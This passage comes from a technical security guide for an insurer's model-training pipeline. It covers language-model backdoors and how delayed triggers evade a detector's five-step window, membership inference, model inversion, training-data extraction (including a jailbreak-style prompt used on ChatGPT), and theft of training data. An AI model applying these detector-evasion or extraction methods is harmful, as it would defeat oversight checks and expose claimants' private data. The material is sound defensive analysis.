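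*Beyond Static Cues* (2026) reports results for a more difficult case. It describes a detector for models that read images and text. By default, the detector examines the first five steps of an answer. For backdoors with two triggers, its F1 score was between about 84% and 91%. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught). The researchers then delayed the harmful part of the answer, as an attacker who knew about the five-step window might do.

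| Delay | F1, five-step window | Successful attacks | F1, twelve-step window | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 61.5% | 36.7% | 74.2% | 13.3% |
| 7 tokens | 44.0% | 43.3% | 71.9% | 3.3% |

A longer window recovered much of the loss, but an attacker could respond with a longer delay. The detector also needs reference examples, and the main experiments used 64. Poisoning up to 5% of them had little effect on detecting simple triggers, but performance dropped substantially at 10%. The insurer should take its reference claims from before the labelling firm's contract began.

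A high F1 can also overstate a detector's usefulness, because triggered inputs are rare outside the laboratory. Suppose a detector catches 90% of triggered claims and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. In a test set with equal numbers of both, its F1 is 90%. If 2,000 claims reached the API in a week and five contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 200 false alarms and four or five correct ones, and handlers would soon stop reading its alerts.

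### Retraining from a clean snapshot

If the insurer finds a backdoor in its fine-tuned model, it can fine-tune the public model again in the next weekly run, once it has decided which data are clean. If the worker started twenty-five weeks ago, a snapshot from last month contains most of his false labels, and reverting to one from half a year ago would discard thousands of labels from honest workers. If the insurer knows which worker chose each label, it can remove all of his, including those that look correct, and keep the rest.

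The team should then repeat the triggered test on the new model and compare its attack success rate with that of a model trained without the firm's labels. A small difference could be chance, so the test needs enough claims to distinguish, for example, a rate of 3% from one of 10%.

Researchers have also tried to repair models without retraining, for instance by pruning, which removes the parts that seem responsible for the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* shows that this can be difficult, because features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next. Removing certain other features did suppress the behaviour, but the researchers could check this because they knew the trigger, which the insurer might not know.

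Retraining on clean claims does not reliably remove a backdoor that came with the public model. The insurer would have to switch to another publisher's model, preferably one not derived from the same original. It could also replace the language model for the category decision with a small classifier trained from scratch on its own verified claims. That would protect the payment decision from a backdoor at F2, but not the draft replies.

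## Recovering training data from a trained model

Some attackers want to extract real data from the insurer's pipeline rather than poison it with false data. Training leaves traces of the examples in a model's parameters, so a broker with an ordinary API account may be able to learn about other people's claims without accessing the training store (D5), just by sending text to the model (F13) and studying the answers (F14).

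Reviewers often confuse three attacks that reveal training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs to work out a sensitive detail. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce memorised passages. The maturity levels below come from the July 2026 release of ATLAS.

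| Attack | Closest ATLAS entry | What the attacker must know | What the API must return | What he learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | AML.T0024.000 Infer Training Data Membership (Feasible) | The whole record | Confidence scores, or many plain answers | Whether the record was in the training set |
| Model inversion | AML.T0024.001 Invert AI Model (Feasible) | A person's name or other details | Usually confidence scores | A likely value for the missing detail, or a typical example of a category |
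| Training-data extraction | AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage (Demonstrated) | Nothing, or the words that come before the secret | Generated text | A passage from the training data |

The ATLAS entries fit these attacks only loosely. MITRE's membership entry also covers "global characteristics" of the training data, such as the share of claims that involve theft, which is a business secret rather than a fact about any claimant. AML.T0057 covers leaks from training data, from databases connected to a language model, and from other users, so its higher grade may rest on leaks unrelated to memorisation. Kiribuchi and colleagues add that ATLAS does not include attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses one missing detail about a known person. NIST groups that attack with inversion under "Reconstruction", so a team can cite AML.T0024.001 for it and explain the difference in a note.

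### Membership inference as a test on a record's loss

Because training reduces the error, or loss, on each example, a model usually has a lower loss on records it trained on than on similar records it has never seen. For a model that sorts claims, the loss on a claim $x$ with the correct category $y$ is

$$\ell = -\ln p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's confidence in that category. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a confidence of 0.70 gives 0.36. The insurer's API returns the confidence in whichever category the model chooses. A broker who knows a claim's text and correct category can therefore calculate the loss whenever the model gets the category right.

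In the simplest version of the attack, which Samuel Yeom and colleagues analysed in 2018, the attacker treats every record whose loss is below a set threshold as a member of the training set. This produces many mistakes, because some claims are easy to predict. A plain letter about a burst pipe may have a low loss even if the model never trained on it.

To correct for this, the attacker can train models of his own. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the attacker trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with the record and some without it, and compares their outputs. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, turns the comparison into a ratio:

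$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{training included the record})}{p(\ell \mid \text{training left it out})}$$

The attacker estimates both probabilities from his own models and puts the target's loss into the formula. A high $\Lambda$ suggests that the record was in the training set. The comparison models are expensive if he has to train a language model from scratch. They are much cheaper in the insurer's case, because anyone can download the public model from F2, and a large brokerage can fine-tune copies of it on thousands of its own clients' claims.

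### Why average accuracy misleads

Two rates measure how well such an attack works. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records that the attacker mistakes for training records. The hypothetical example below applies two attacks to 10,000 training records and 10,000 other records.

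| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 60% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 52% |
| Correct when the attacker says "member" | 60% | 98% |

Attack A has the higher average accuracy, and attack B scores close to chance, but B's "member" verdicts are more reliable. B correctly identifies 500 people and wrongly flags ten, while A correctly identifies 6,000 and wrongly flags 4,000. If only one in ten of the tested records had been in the training set, 14% of A's "member" verdicts would be correct, compared with 85% of B's. For this reason, the LiRA paper argues that researchers should report the TPR at a low FPR. The insurer should do the same when it tests its own model.

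The broker may learn little from a successful test, because he must already have the text of the claim and finds out only that the insurer trained on it. He would learn much more if the insurer trained a separate model on suspected frauds, because a claim's presence in that training data would show that the insurer suspected fraud.

### Faulty membership tests on language models

Several teams have reported membership tests that work well on large language models, but many of these results come from faulty experiments. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers treated texts from before a model's data cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. The two groups differ in topics, names and events, so a program can separate them without detecting anything about training. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes,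 Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies of this type reported an AUC of about 0.8. (AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.) In controlled tests, the same methods often barely beat guessing. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues) also attributes most apparent successes to badly designed experiments, but argues that membership inference can still work when the attacker tests many documents together.

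The insurer's data scientist could easily make the same mistake. If she compares last year's claims, which the model trained on, with this week's unseen claims, differences in prices and storms may look like a privacy leak. She should instead compare the training claims with a random sample from the same weeks that was held out of training.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the weak results came from weak attacks. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 comparison models in the main experiments. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but among models trained only once on their data, its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. Training had a stronger effect than size in one comparison, where the AUC was 0.620 for a model trained once on each example and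 0.744 for one trained twice on half the examples.

The conference version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that many decisions about whether an individual record was in the training data were so unstable that they could not be distinguished from coin flips. An attacker could do better than chance over thousands of records and still have no reliable answer about one person.

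These results come from pre-training on huge datasets. The insurer fine-tunes on a small one and may go through it several times, which makes memorisation more likely. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of the current range, with TPRs from 0.8% to 7.5% at an FPR of 1% in two sets of its results. Guessing would give a TPR of 1%. At the highest figure, an attacker could identify about one training record in thirteen at that FPR, which is modest but not negligible for an insurer with health details in its files.

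Weekly retraining may also help the attacker. Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2020) found that comparing a language model before and after an update can reveal details of the data that changed. A broker could send the same claim every Monday and watch for a sudden rise in the model's confidence.

### Model inversion and facts about populations

Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014 with a medical example. Their target was a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's age, weight, genes and other details. The attacker knew a patient's ordinary details and actual dose, $y$, but not the genes. He tried each possible variant $v$ and kept the one that best explained the dose:

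$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v}\ P(v)\,\Pr\bigl(y \mid f(x_{\text{known}}, v)\bigr)$$

where $P(v)$ is how common the variant is in the population and $f$ is the model. This predicted patients' genes better than guessing from their ordinary details did.

In a second study in 2015, Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart attacked a face-recognition model. Given a person's name, their program adjusted an image until the model was as confident as possible that it showed that person. The result was blurry, but the best crowd workers could use it to pick the person out of a line-up 95% of the time.

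Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in 2016 that the warfarin result did not show a leak of training data. Genes affect the dose a patient needs, so anyone who knows the dose can estimate the genes, and the model merely describes this relationship. The attack would work about as well on a patient whose record had never been in the training set, so deleting a patient's record would not protect him.

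The objection is less convincing for the face-recognition model because each of its categories was a single person, so a typical example of the category looked like that person. In the insurer's model, a category may contain thousands of claims, and a typical burst-pipe claim doesn't describe any particular person. A rare category with only three claims would be closer to the face-recognition case.

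A team can separate the two kinds of result by running the same attack on people inside and outside the training set. Only the difference in success between the two groups is evidence of a leak from the training data. The rest can still harm people, but cleaning up individual records would not prevent that harm. The insurer would have to restrict who can query the model or stop using the sensitive feature.

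### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Extraction is the most direct of the three attacks because the attacker obtains the actual text. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and used membership tests to choose 1,800 that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data, including some that contained names, phone numbers and addresses. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises later work, which found that extraction becomes easier as models grow and as a passage appears more often in the training data.

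Training a chatbot to act as an assistant makes it less likely to continue a passage word for word, but it can still be made to reproduce its training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its usual behaviour, and used it to recover more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200 in API fees.

Newer models still memorise training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering 97.5% of one book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It reports recovering only 4.0% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from GPT-4.1, but that was still about 3,200 words. Both models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors. They also may not hold for a policyholder's letter, which may appear once in D5, because famous books appear in many copies and quotations on the web.

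*Retracing the Past* (2025) describes an attack that needs more than an API account, because the attacker must first fine-tune the model. The attack extracted memorised text at rates of up to 18.8% from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8% for an earlier fine-tuning attack under similar conditions. Brokers cannot fine-tune the insurer's model, so the design already blocks this attack.

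Fine-tuning also makes the insurer's own tests harder to interpret. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can bring out text that a model memorised in earlier training. If the insurer's model produces a stranger's phone number, the team has to search D5 before deciding whether the number leaked from a claim or came with the public model.

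Stopping training early is unlikely to prevent memorisation of the claims themselves. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters and found significant memorisation early in fine-tuning, before the models reached their best results on validation data. An engineer who stops training at the point of best performance will therefore stop after significant memorisation has occurred.

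### When a match counts as memorisation

A model can also produce a training passage without having memorised it, because some sentences are easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that researchers should also run every extraction test on comparable text from outside the training data. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and of 5,000 newer ones.

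| Length of continuation | Matches on training passages | False-positive rate from newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions would therefore be expected even on text the model had never seen. Longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of extraction. The unseen passages were newer than the training passages, and Hayes and colleagues criticised membership tests for the same weakness of comparing text from different dates. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they could match the two groups only as well as the available data allowed. If newer articles are harder to predict, the true share of false positives is higher than a quarter.

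They also distinguish what a model has memorised from what an attacker could realistically obtain. In their matched comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

The insurer can measure extraction directly with canaries, which are invented secrets that testers put into the training data of a test copy. Carlini and colleagues proposed a score for them in 2019. For a secret with $|R|$ possible values, the tester ranks all the values by how likely the model is to produce them and calculates

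$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

A six-digit policy number has a million possible values. If the true number ranks first, the exposure is about 20, and if it ranks in the middle, the exposure is 1. The data scientist can test how much repetition matters by planting some canaries once and others five or twenty times. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a similar design with phone numbers in the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. The researchers varied the number of repetitions, fine-tuned two small models, and gave each one the text preceding a phone number.

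She should also run membership tests, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extraction and membership inference. A record that is hard to extract may still be easy to identify as part of the training data.

### Removing duplicates and sensitive fields

The cheapest control is to train on less personal data. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel (2022) found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, language models generated it about a thousand times more often than a passage that appeared once. The insurer's pipeline creates such repetition, because a claimant's phone number may appear in the claim form, in each letter and in every reply that quotes an earlier letter. Removing identical documents would leave these copies in place, so the preparation job has to look for repeated passages and details inside documents.

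Removing the details altogether is better still. The model can recognise a burst pipe without the claimant's name, and ordinary software can insert the name into a draft reply afterwards. The preparation job could replace names, phone numbers and policy numbers with placeholders before it writes to D5. If the API made the same replacements in incoming claims, it would also remove the builder's name used as the trigger in the backdoor example.

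An automatic redaction program that finds 98% of 200,000 personal details leaves 4,000 in the data. It may also miss facts that identify someone without naming them, such as a reference to the only bakery in a village. MITRE does not link its "Sanitize Training Data" mitigation to any of the three attacks, since that entry is mainly about poisoned data. A team that chooses its controls from the links in ATLAS would overlook removing personal details as a defence against these attacks.

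### Less output detail and fewer queries

To counter membership inference and inversion, MITRE recommends returning less detail (AML.M0002) and limiting queries (AML.M0004). The insurer could remove the confidence score from F14, or replace it with "high", "medium" and "low". Fredrikson and his co-authors found that rounding confidence scores to the nearest 0.1 stopped their face reconstruction.

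Removing the confidence score is less effective against membership inference. Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who sees only the chosen category can send many slightly altered versions of a record and observe when the category changes. Without the score, the attack is slower and easier to notice, but still possible. Removing the score has no effect on extraction, because the attacker needs only the draft reply.

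Query limits work best against attacks that depend on volume. A broker limited to 200 claims a day could send 50,000 over a year of 250 working days. That would give him a 95% chance of obtaining any passage with at least a 1 in 17,000 chance of appearing in each answer. A limit of 50 a day would raise that threshold to about 1 in 4,200. Neither limit protects a passage that the model produces on the first attempt, and MITRE warns that query limits may fail against attacks that need few requests. MITRE also advises watching for people who spread their requests over several accounts, so the insurer should count queries by brokerage, as with the cap on ratings.

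Checking the draft reply is probably more useful against extraction. MITRE's entry on guardrails (AML.M0020) includes scanning a model's answers for personal information. The insurer could use a simple version that blocks any phone number, policy number or name in the reply that does not appear in the incoming claim or an approved list of company contacts. This would miss a private story that contains no such details.

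### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training procedure that includes random noise. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

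A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The term $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, and teams usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $S$ contain every model for which the attacker would answer "member". If the record was in the training set, the probability of that answer is his TPR, and if it was not, the probability is his FPR. Therefore

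$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The next table gives the highest possible TPR when $\delta$ is negligible.

| $\varepsilon$ | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit | 30% |

At an FPR of 1%, $\varepsilon = 8$ gives a limit of about 2,981%, which rules nothing out because no rate can exceed 100%. The limit for $\varepsilon = 2$ is 7.4%, close to the best rate in the fine-tuning results above, so this guarantee might not reduce the average success of known attacks by much. But it covers every record, including the most unusual ones, and every attack, including those not yet invented, however many queries the attacker sends.

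The usual training method is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. In an ordinary training step, the program follows the average correction from a batch of $B$ examples. DP-SGD first shrinks any correction $g_i$ that is longer than a fixed length $C$, then adds random noise $z$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right)$$

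The shrinking ensures that no example can move the parameters far, and the noise hides whatever influence is left.

The guarantee applies to a single record, and the engineers choose what counts as one. If they choose single documents, the guarantee is weaker for a policyholder with ten letters in D5, who has ten times the stated $\varepsilon$. The insurer should therefore treat everything about one person as one record.

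The other problem is weekly retraining. If a claim stays in the training set for a year, it influences 52 models, and an attacker can query each of them. In the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$ values add up, so 52 models with $\varepsilon = 2$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 104. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with every release. The insurer could retrain less often or limit how many training runs use each claim.

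None of MITRE's mitigations from AML.M0003 to AML.M0036 names differential privacy, so a team that looks for controls only in ATLAS may never consider it.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Noise makes a model less accurate, especially when $\varepsilon$ is small or there is little training data. Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy fell from about 80% without differential privacy to 73% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 67% at $\varepsilon = 2$.

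Differential privacy reduces accuracy less when it is used to fine-tune a pretrained model. Da Yu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 87.8% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 6.7$, compared with 90.2% without privacy. But the guarantee was weak, because an $\varepsilon$ of 6.7 gives no useful limit at an FPR of 1%. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch at $\varepsilon = 2$. Google found no detectable memorisation and described the model's usefulness as similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

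Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov (2019) found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples. The insurer's model might sort burst-pipe claims almost as well as before but do much worse on landslide claims. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated how the added noise would affect patients and found that enough noise to stop their attack would have raised the risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

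A large $\varepsilon$ can still be useful in practice. In the 2019 canary study, DP-SGD greatly reduced exposure even with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee. The insurer could reasonably choose $\varepsilon = 8$ because its own canary tests improve, as long as nobody describes the result as a proven limit on membership inference.

### A Feasible grade and sensitive data

ATLAS grades membership inference and inversion as Feasible, so it is fair to rate them less likely than a stolen password. The grade is a weak reason to leave them out of a review, though, because real attacks could easily leave no incident for MITRE to record. The queries look like ordinary use of the API, and a broker who learns something has no reason to announce it.

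The grade also does not measure the harm. An insurer's files may describe injuries, illnesses and family disputes, and nobody can replace a medical history the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. The same attack on a model trained only on published product reviews would probably not be serious enough to include among the five scenarios.

The insurer can test its own model, so it does not have to rely on the grade. A few days of work with canaries and randomly held-out claims would give the team an exposure score and a TPR at a low FPR. Redacting the data, removing the confidence score and checking the replies are easy enough that the sensitivity of the claims alone justifies them. Differentially private training is harder to justify without a poor test result, because it makes the model worse for everyone who uses it. It also does not protect against an intruder who copies D5, because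 the copy contains every claim as the insurer stored it.

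## Theft of training data from repositories and storage

In the last of the team's five scenarios, an intruder enters at B2 with a stolen employee password and copies the training set. The team rated this scenario more harmful than any other candidate.

### From a stolen password to a copied dataset

Most of the steps are ordinary computer intrusion, and they fall under several ATLAS tactics. In the version below, the password belongs to a data engineer. The maturity levels and ATT&CK references come from the July 2026 file, in which MITRE grades all but one of the techniques as Realized.

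| What the intruder does | ATLAS technique | Maturity | ATT&CK counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in as the engineer | AML.T0012 Valid Accounts | Realized | T1078 |
| Finds the preparation job's key in a configuration file | AML.T0055 Unsecured Credentials | Realized | T1552 |
| Lists the stores that the key opens | AML.T0007 Discover AI Artifacts | Demonstrated | None |
| Copies the training set from D5 | AML.T0035 AI Artifact Collection | Realized | None |
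| Copies past claims from D2 | AML.T0036 Data from Information Repositories | Realized | T1213 |
| Copies test files from the engineer's laptop | AML.T0037 Data from Local System | Realized | T1005 |
| Sends the copies to a server outside the company | AML.T0025 Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Realized | The whole Exfiltration tactic |

The intruder may not need the first two steps. MITRE's *Code Repositories* describes attackers who search public sites such as GitHub for information about a victim and sometimes find passwords or API keys published by accident. If an engineer uploads a script that contains the preparation job's key, anyone who finds it can access the stores directly.

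The three copying steps take data from different places, and the same claim may be in all three. A team that looks only at AML.T0035, because that entry mentions datasets, might protect D5 and leave two other copies of the claim exposed. Filtering the catalogue for generative AI hides the backdoor trigger, and it would also hide the stolen login and the removal of the data, because MITRE lists five of these seven techniques only under "Enterprise".

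Microsoft's AI Red Team followed much of this route in a 2020 exercise against an internal Azure service. According to MITRE, the team entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and the training data, and took both out by conventional means. It then used them offline to craft inputs that fooled the production model. The theft prepared for another attack, so reviewers should ask what a thief could do with the data. At the insurer, a fraudster with a copy of D5 could study thousands of labelled claims to learn which kinds the company pays without an inspection.

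### What AML.T0036 covers

AML.T0036 applies to any tool people use to store and share information. MITRE's examples are SharePoint, Confluence (software for internal wikis) and enterprise databases such as SQL Server. The insurer's document store, D2, fits the definition, although nobody built it for machine learning. The engineers' wiki also fits, because although it contains no claims, it may contain D5's location and login instructions.

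The corresponding ATT&CK entry, MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* (T1213, 2018), is older and more detailed. It adds customer databases, code repositories and messaging platforms such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. It also lists what an attacker may find in them, including network diagrams, test passwords, source code and customers' personal details. One of its examples is the SolarWinds compromise, in which the hacking group APT29 read victims' internal wikis to learn about their products and operations.

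The longer list would help the insurer's reviewers find copies that are missing from their diagram. For example, an engineer discussing a puzzling label in a chat channel may paste in the whole claim. Everyone in the channel can then read the claim, and it stays there even after somebody deletes the original from D2.

T1213 also covers attackers who misuse a platform's sharing features to send documents outside the organisation. According to the entry, companies often accidentally give too many people access to repositories, especially cloud databases, sometimes including people who have not logged in. A scenario about a stolen password would miss this last case, because the attacker needs no password.

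### How a copy undoes the access rules of its source

Training pipelines make theft easier because they collect restricted records in one place. Suppose D2 holds 100,000 past claims, including 2,000 about serious injuries. A claims handler can open only her own team's claims, and only twelve specialists can open the injury claims. The preparation job needs examples from every team, so the engineers let its service account (an account used by a program) read everything. The job writes the claims to D5, where any account with read access can read the whole store, including the injury claims.

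Let $A_s(r)$ be the set of people who can read record $r$ in store $s$. The people who can read it somewhere are

$$A(r) = \bigcup_s A_s(r)$$

so another copy can enlarge this group but never shrink it. If six data engineers can read D5, the number of people with access to an injury claim rises from twelve to eighteen. That looks like a small change, but it matters more to a thief with one stolen password.

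| Stolen login | Claims he can read | Injury claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | 3,000 | 0 |
| Injury specialist | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Data engineer, before the insurer builds the pipeline | 0 | 0 |
| Data engineer, after the insurer builds the pipeline | 100,000 | 2,000 |

The copies also don't reflect later changes to the access rules. If a manager restricts a claim in D2 on Tuesday because of a lawsuit, the engineers can still read last Sunday's copy in D5. The next weekly run could correct D5 if it checks the restrictions, but it would not change older snapshots. A company that keeps every weekly training set for a year has up to 52 copies of a claim it believes it has deleted.

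Reviewers can test for this by choosing one restricted record and writing down who can read each copy of it. For an injury claim, that means checking D2, the labelling firm, D5 and its snapshots, the ratings log (where a draft reply may repeat the details) and any test files on laptops. The simplest fix is to stop the preparation job from reading injury claims. The model would then learn nothing from them, and handlers would probably have to sort that 2% of claims themselves.

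### Four incidents, from an open link to a breached vendor

In the best-documented exposure, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on GitHub so that others could download image-recognition models from a cloud storage account. The link gave access to the whole account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. It also let visitors overwrite and delete files. The link became public in July 2020, and the researchers later extended its expiry date from 2021 to 2051. Microsoft cancelled it in June 2023, two days after the security company Wiz reported it. Wiz disclosed the exposure that September. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data.

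One exposed repository can lead to others, as happened at Clearview AI, which makes a face-recognition tool for police forces and other customers. The company's code repository required a password, but a misconfiguration let anyone register an account. MITRE records that an outside researcher used this in April 2020 to reach production credentials, Slack tokens, and keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE warns that an attacker with access to training data could make the deployed model misclassify chosen inputs. But Clearview told TechCrunch that it had recorded the video to debug a prototype camera, so the case is better evidence about carelessly stored keys than about stolen training data.

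The only known visitors in both cases were security researchers, so the incidents prove exposure but not theft. The attack on PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, did involve theft. From 25 to 30 December 2022, a malicious package on a public software index had the same name as a component of PyTorch's pre-release version, and the standard installer chose it over the genuine one. The package collected environment variables, login keys and the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory. It sent them out inside encrypted DNS queries, the requests that computers normally use to look up internet addresses. If an engineer at the insurer installed such a package, the attacker would get the job's key and any test claims on his laptop without first stealing his password.

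The fourth case concerns Mercor, a supplier that recruits people to produce training data for AI companies. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) traces a breach at Mercor to a malicious update of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to language models. The Next Web (2026) puts the exposed data at about four terabytes. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, this consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

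The breakdown is less well established than the total, since hackers and plaintiffs both have reasons to exaggerate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* reports that Mercor disputes the claims in the lawsuits against it, and that a Meta spokesman confirmed Meta had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating. The public may not know how long the intruders had access.

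The insurer has a similar exposure at F4, which sends 2,000 claims a week to the labelling firm. If the firm keeps them all, it will hold 104,000 after a year, and the insurer's restrictions on D2 and D5 will not protect them. Requiring the firm to delete each claim after four weeks would reduce that to about 8,000. Removing names and policy numbers before sending the claims would make them less useful to a thief.

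### Where to look for controls

ATLAS is a weak starting point for controls against this kind of theft. MITRE links none of the mitigations AML.M0020 through AML.M0036 to AML.T0036. For example, "AI Telemetry Logging" (AML.M0024) covers the inputs and outputs of deployed models and the actions of AI agents, so it could record a broker's questions but not an intruder reading D5. MITRE's D3FEND page for the technique, *Data from Information Repositories*, has no related defensive artifacts yet either.

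Reviewers should therefore take controls from ATT&CK's T1213 entry as well as the general access limits in AML.M0005. For T1213, MITRE recommends regular reviews of accounts and privileges, only necessary access for each account, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), encryption of stored data, and rules for deleting old data. These recommendations apply to any repository, so the team must adapt them to its own jobs and stores.

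Multi-factor authentication, for example, would make the engineer's stolen password much less useful, but it would not protect the preparation job's key, because a program cannot confirm a login on a phone. It would not have kept the researcher out of Clearview's repository either, because he could register his own account.

### Separate roles and short-lived keys

As drawn, the design gives the preparation job one key that can read and write both D2 and D5. The insurer could split that access as follows.

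| Account | D2 | D5 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation job | Read, except injury claims | Write | None |
| Training job | None | Read | Read and write |
| API | None | None | Read |
| Data engineer | None | Read for a few hours, after a colleague approves | None |

An intruder with the preparation job's key could still copy most of D2, but he could no longer change claims there or read D5. He could still use the key to write false data into D5, so the design also needs the checks for poisoned data. With the training job's key, he could read D5 but not alter it. A separate program should download the public web pages into D1, so that the jobs that handle claims need no internet access. Those jobs should have no external DNS access either, because the malicious PyTorch package used DNS to send out the data it stole.

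Limits on network access also matter for the software that runs the training job. Ray, a framework that spreads AI work over many machines, accepts jobs without checking who sent them. MITRE reports that attackers exploited Ray clusters on the open internet for at least seven months. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, calls the missing login check a design decision and expects users to run the software on a safe network. A reviewer who assumes that Ray checks logins could leave the training job with neither a login check nor a closed network.

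Keys should also expire soon after each job finishes. If the preparation job runs for two hours a week, a permanent key works for all 168 hours, while a temporary one that lasts three hours works for less than 2% of the week. This is effective against keys that turn up later in old scripts, backups or chat messages. It does little against an intruder who is already inside when the job runs. If the 100,000 claims take up 5 gigabytes and he can copy 100 megabits per second, he needs

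$$\frac{5 \times 8{,}000}{100} = 400 \text{ seconds}$$

or just under seven minutes. Shortening the key's life from three hours to one would not stop him.

### Deleting snapshots and encrypting what remains

Old snapshots help the insurer recover from poisoning, but a thief who steals them also gets claims that the company would otherwise have deleted. The team has to weigh the two risks, and a single retention period for everything would work poorly both for recovery and for limiting theft.

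A better compromise is to delete each full training set after a few weeks but keep a manifest listing the identifier, version and hash of every record in it. The insurer could then rebuild an old training set from D2 and use the hashes to check that the records had not changed. The rebuilt set would correctly omit any claims the insurer had since deleted. This works only if D2 keeps earlier versions of the remaining claims, so the team should try rebuilding one set before relying on the manifests.

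Encryption protects stored data from someone who steals a disk or copies a backup file without the key, but not from an intruder who logs in with an account that is allowed to read the data. The storage system decrypts the files for that account just as it does for the training job. A reviewer who sees "encrypted at rest" in a design should ask which accounts can decrypt the data.

Encryption is more useful when the insurer gives each store and snapshot its own key. An administrator who manages the disks for D5 would not automatically be able to read the claims, and destroying a snapshot's key would make every copy of that snapshot unreadable, including forgotten backups. But the training job needs decrypted claims, and a temporary file it leaves behind may contain them in plain text.

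### Access logs and alerts on bulk reads

In its detection advice for T1213, MITRE suggests looking for bursts of downloads, access by scripts, and people who read repositories they do not normally use. The insurer could begin with a daily limit. If a busy handler opens 40 claims a day, a limit of 200 would rarely interrupt her work. An intruder who wanted $N$ claims and had $k$ stolen accounts, each with a daily limit of $L$, would need at least

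$$t = \frac{N}{kL}$$

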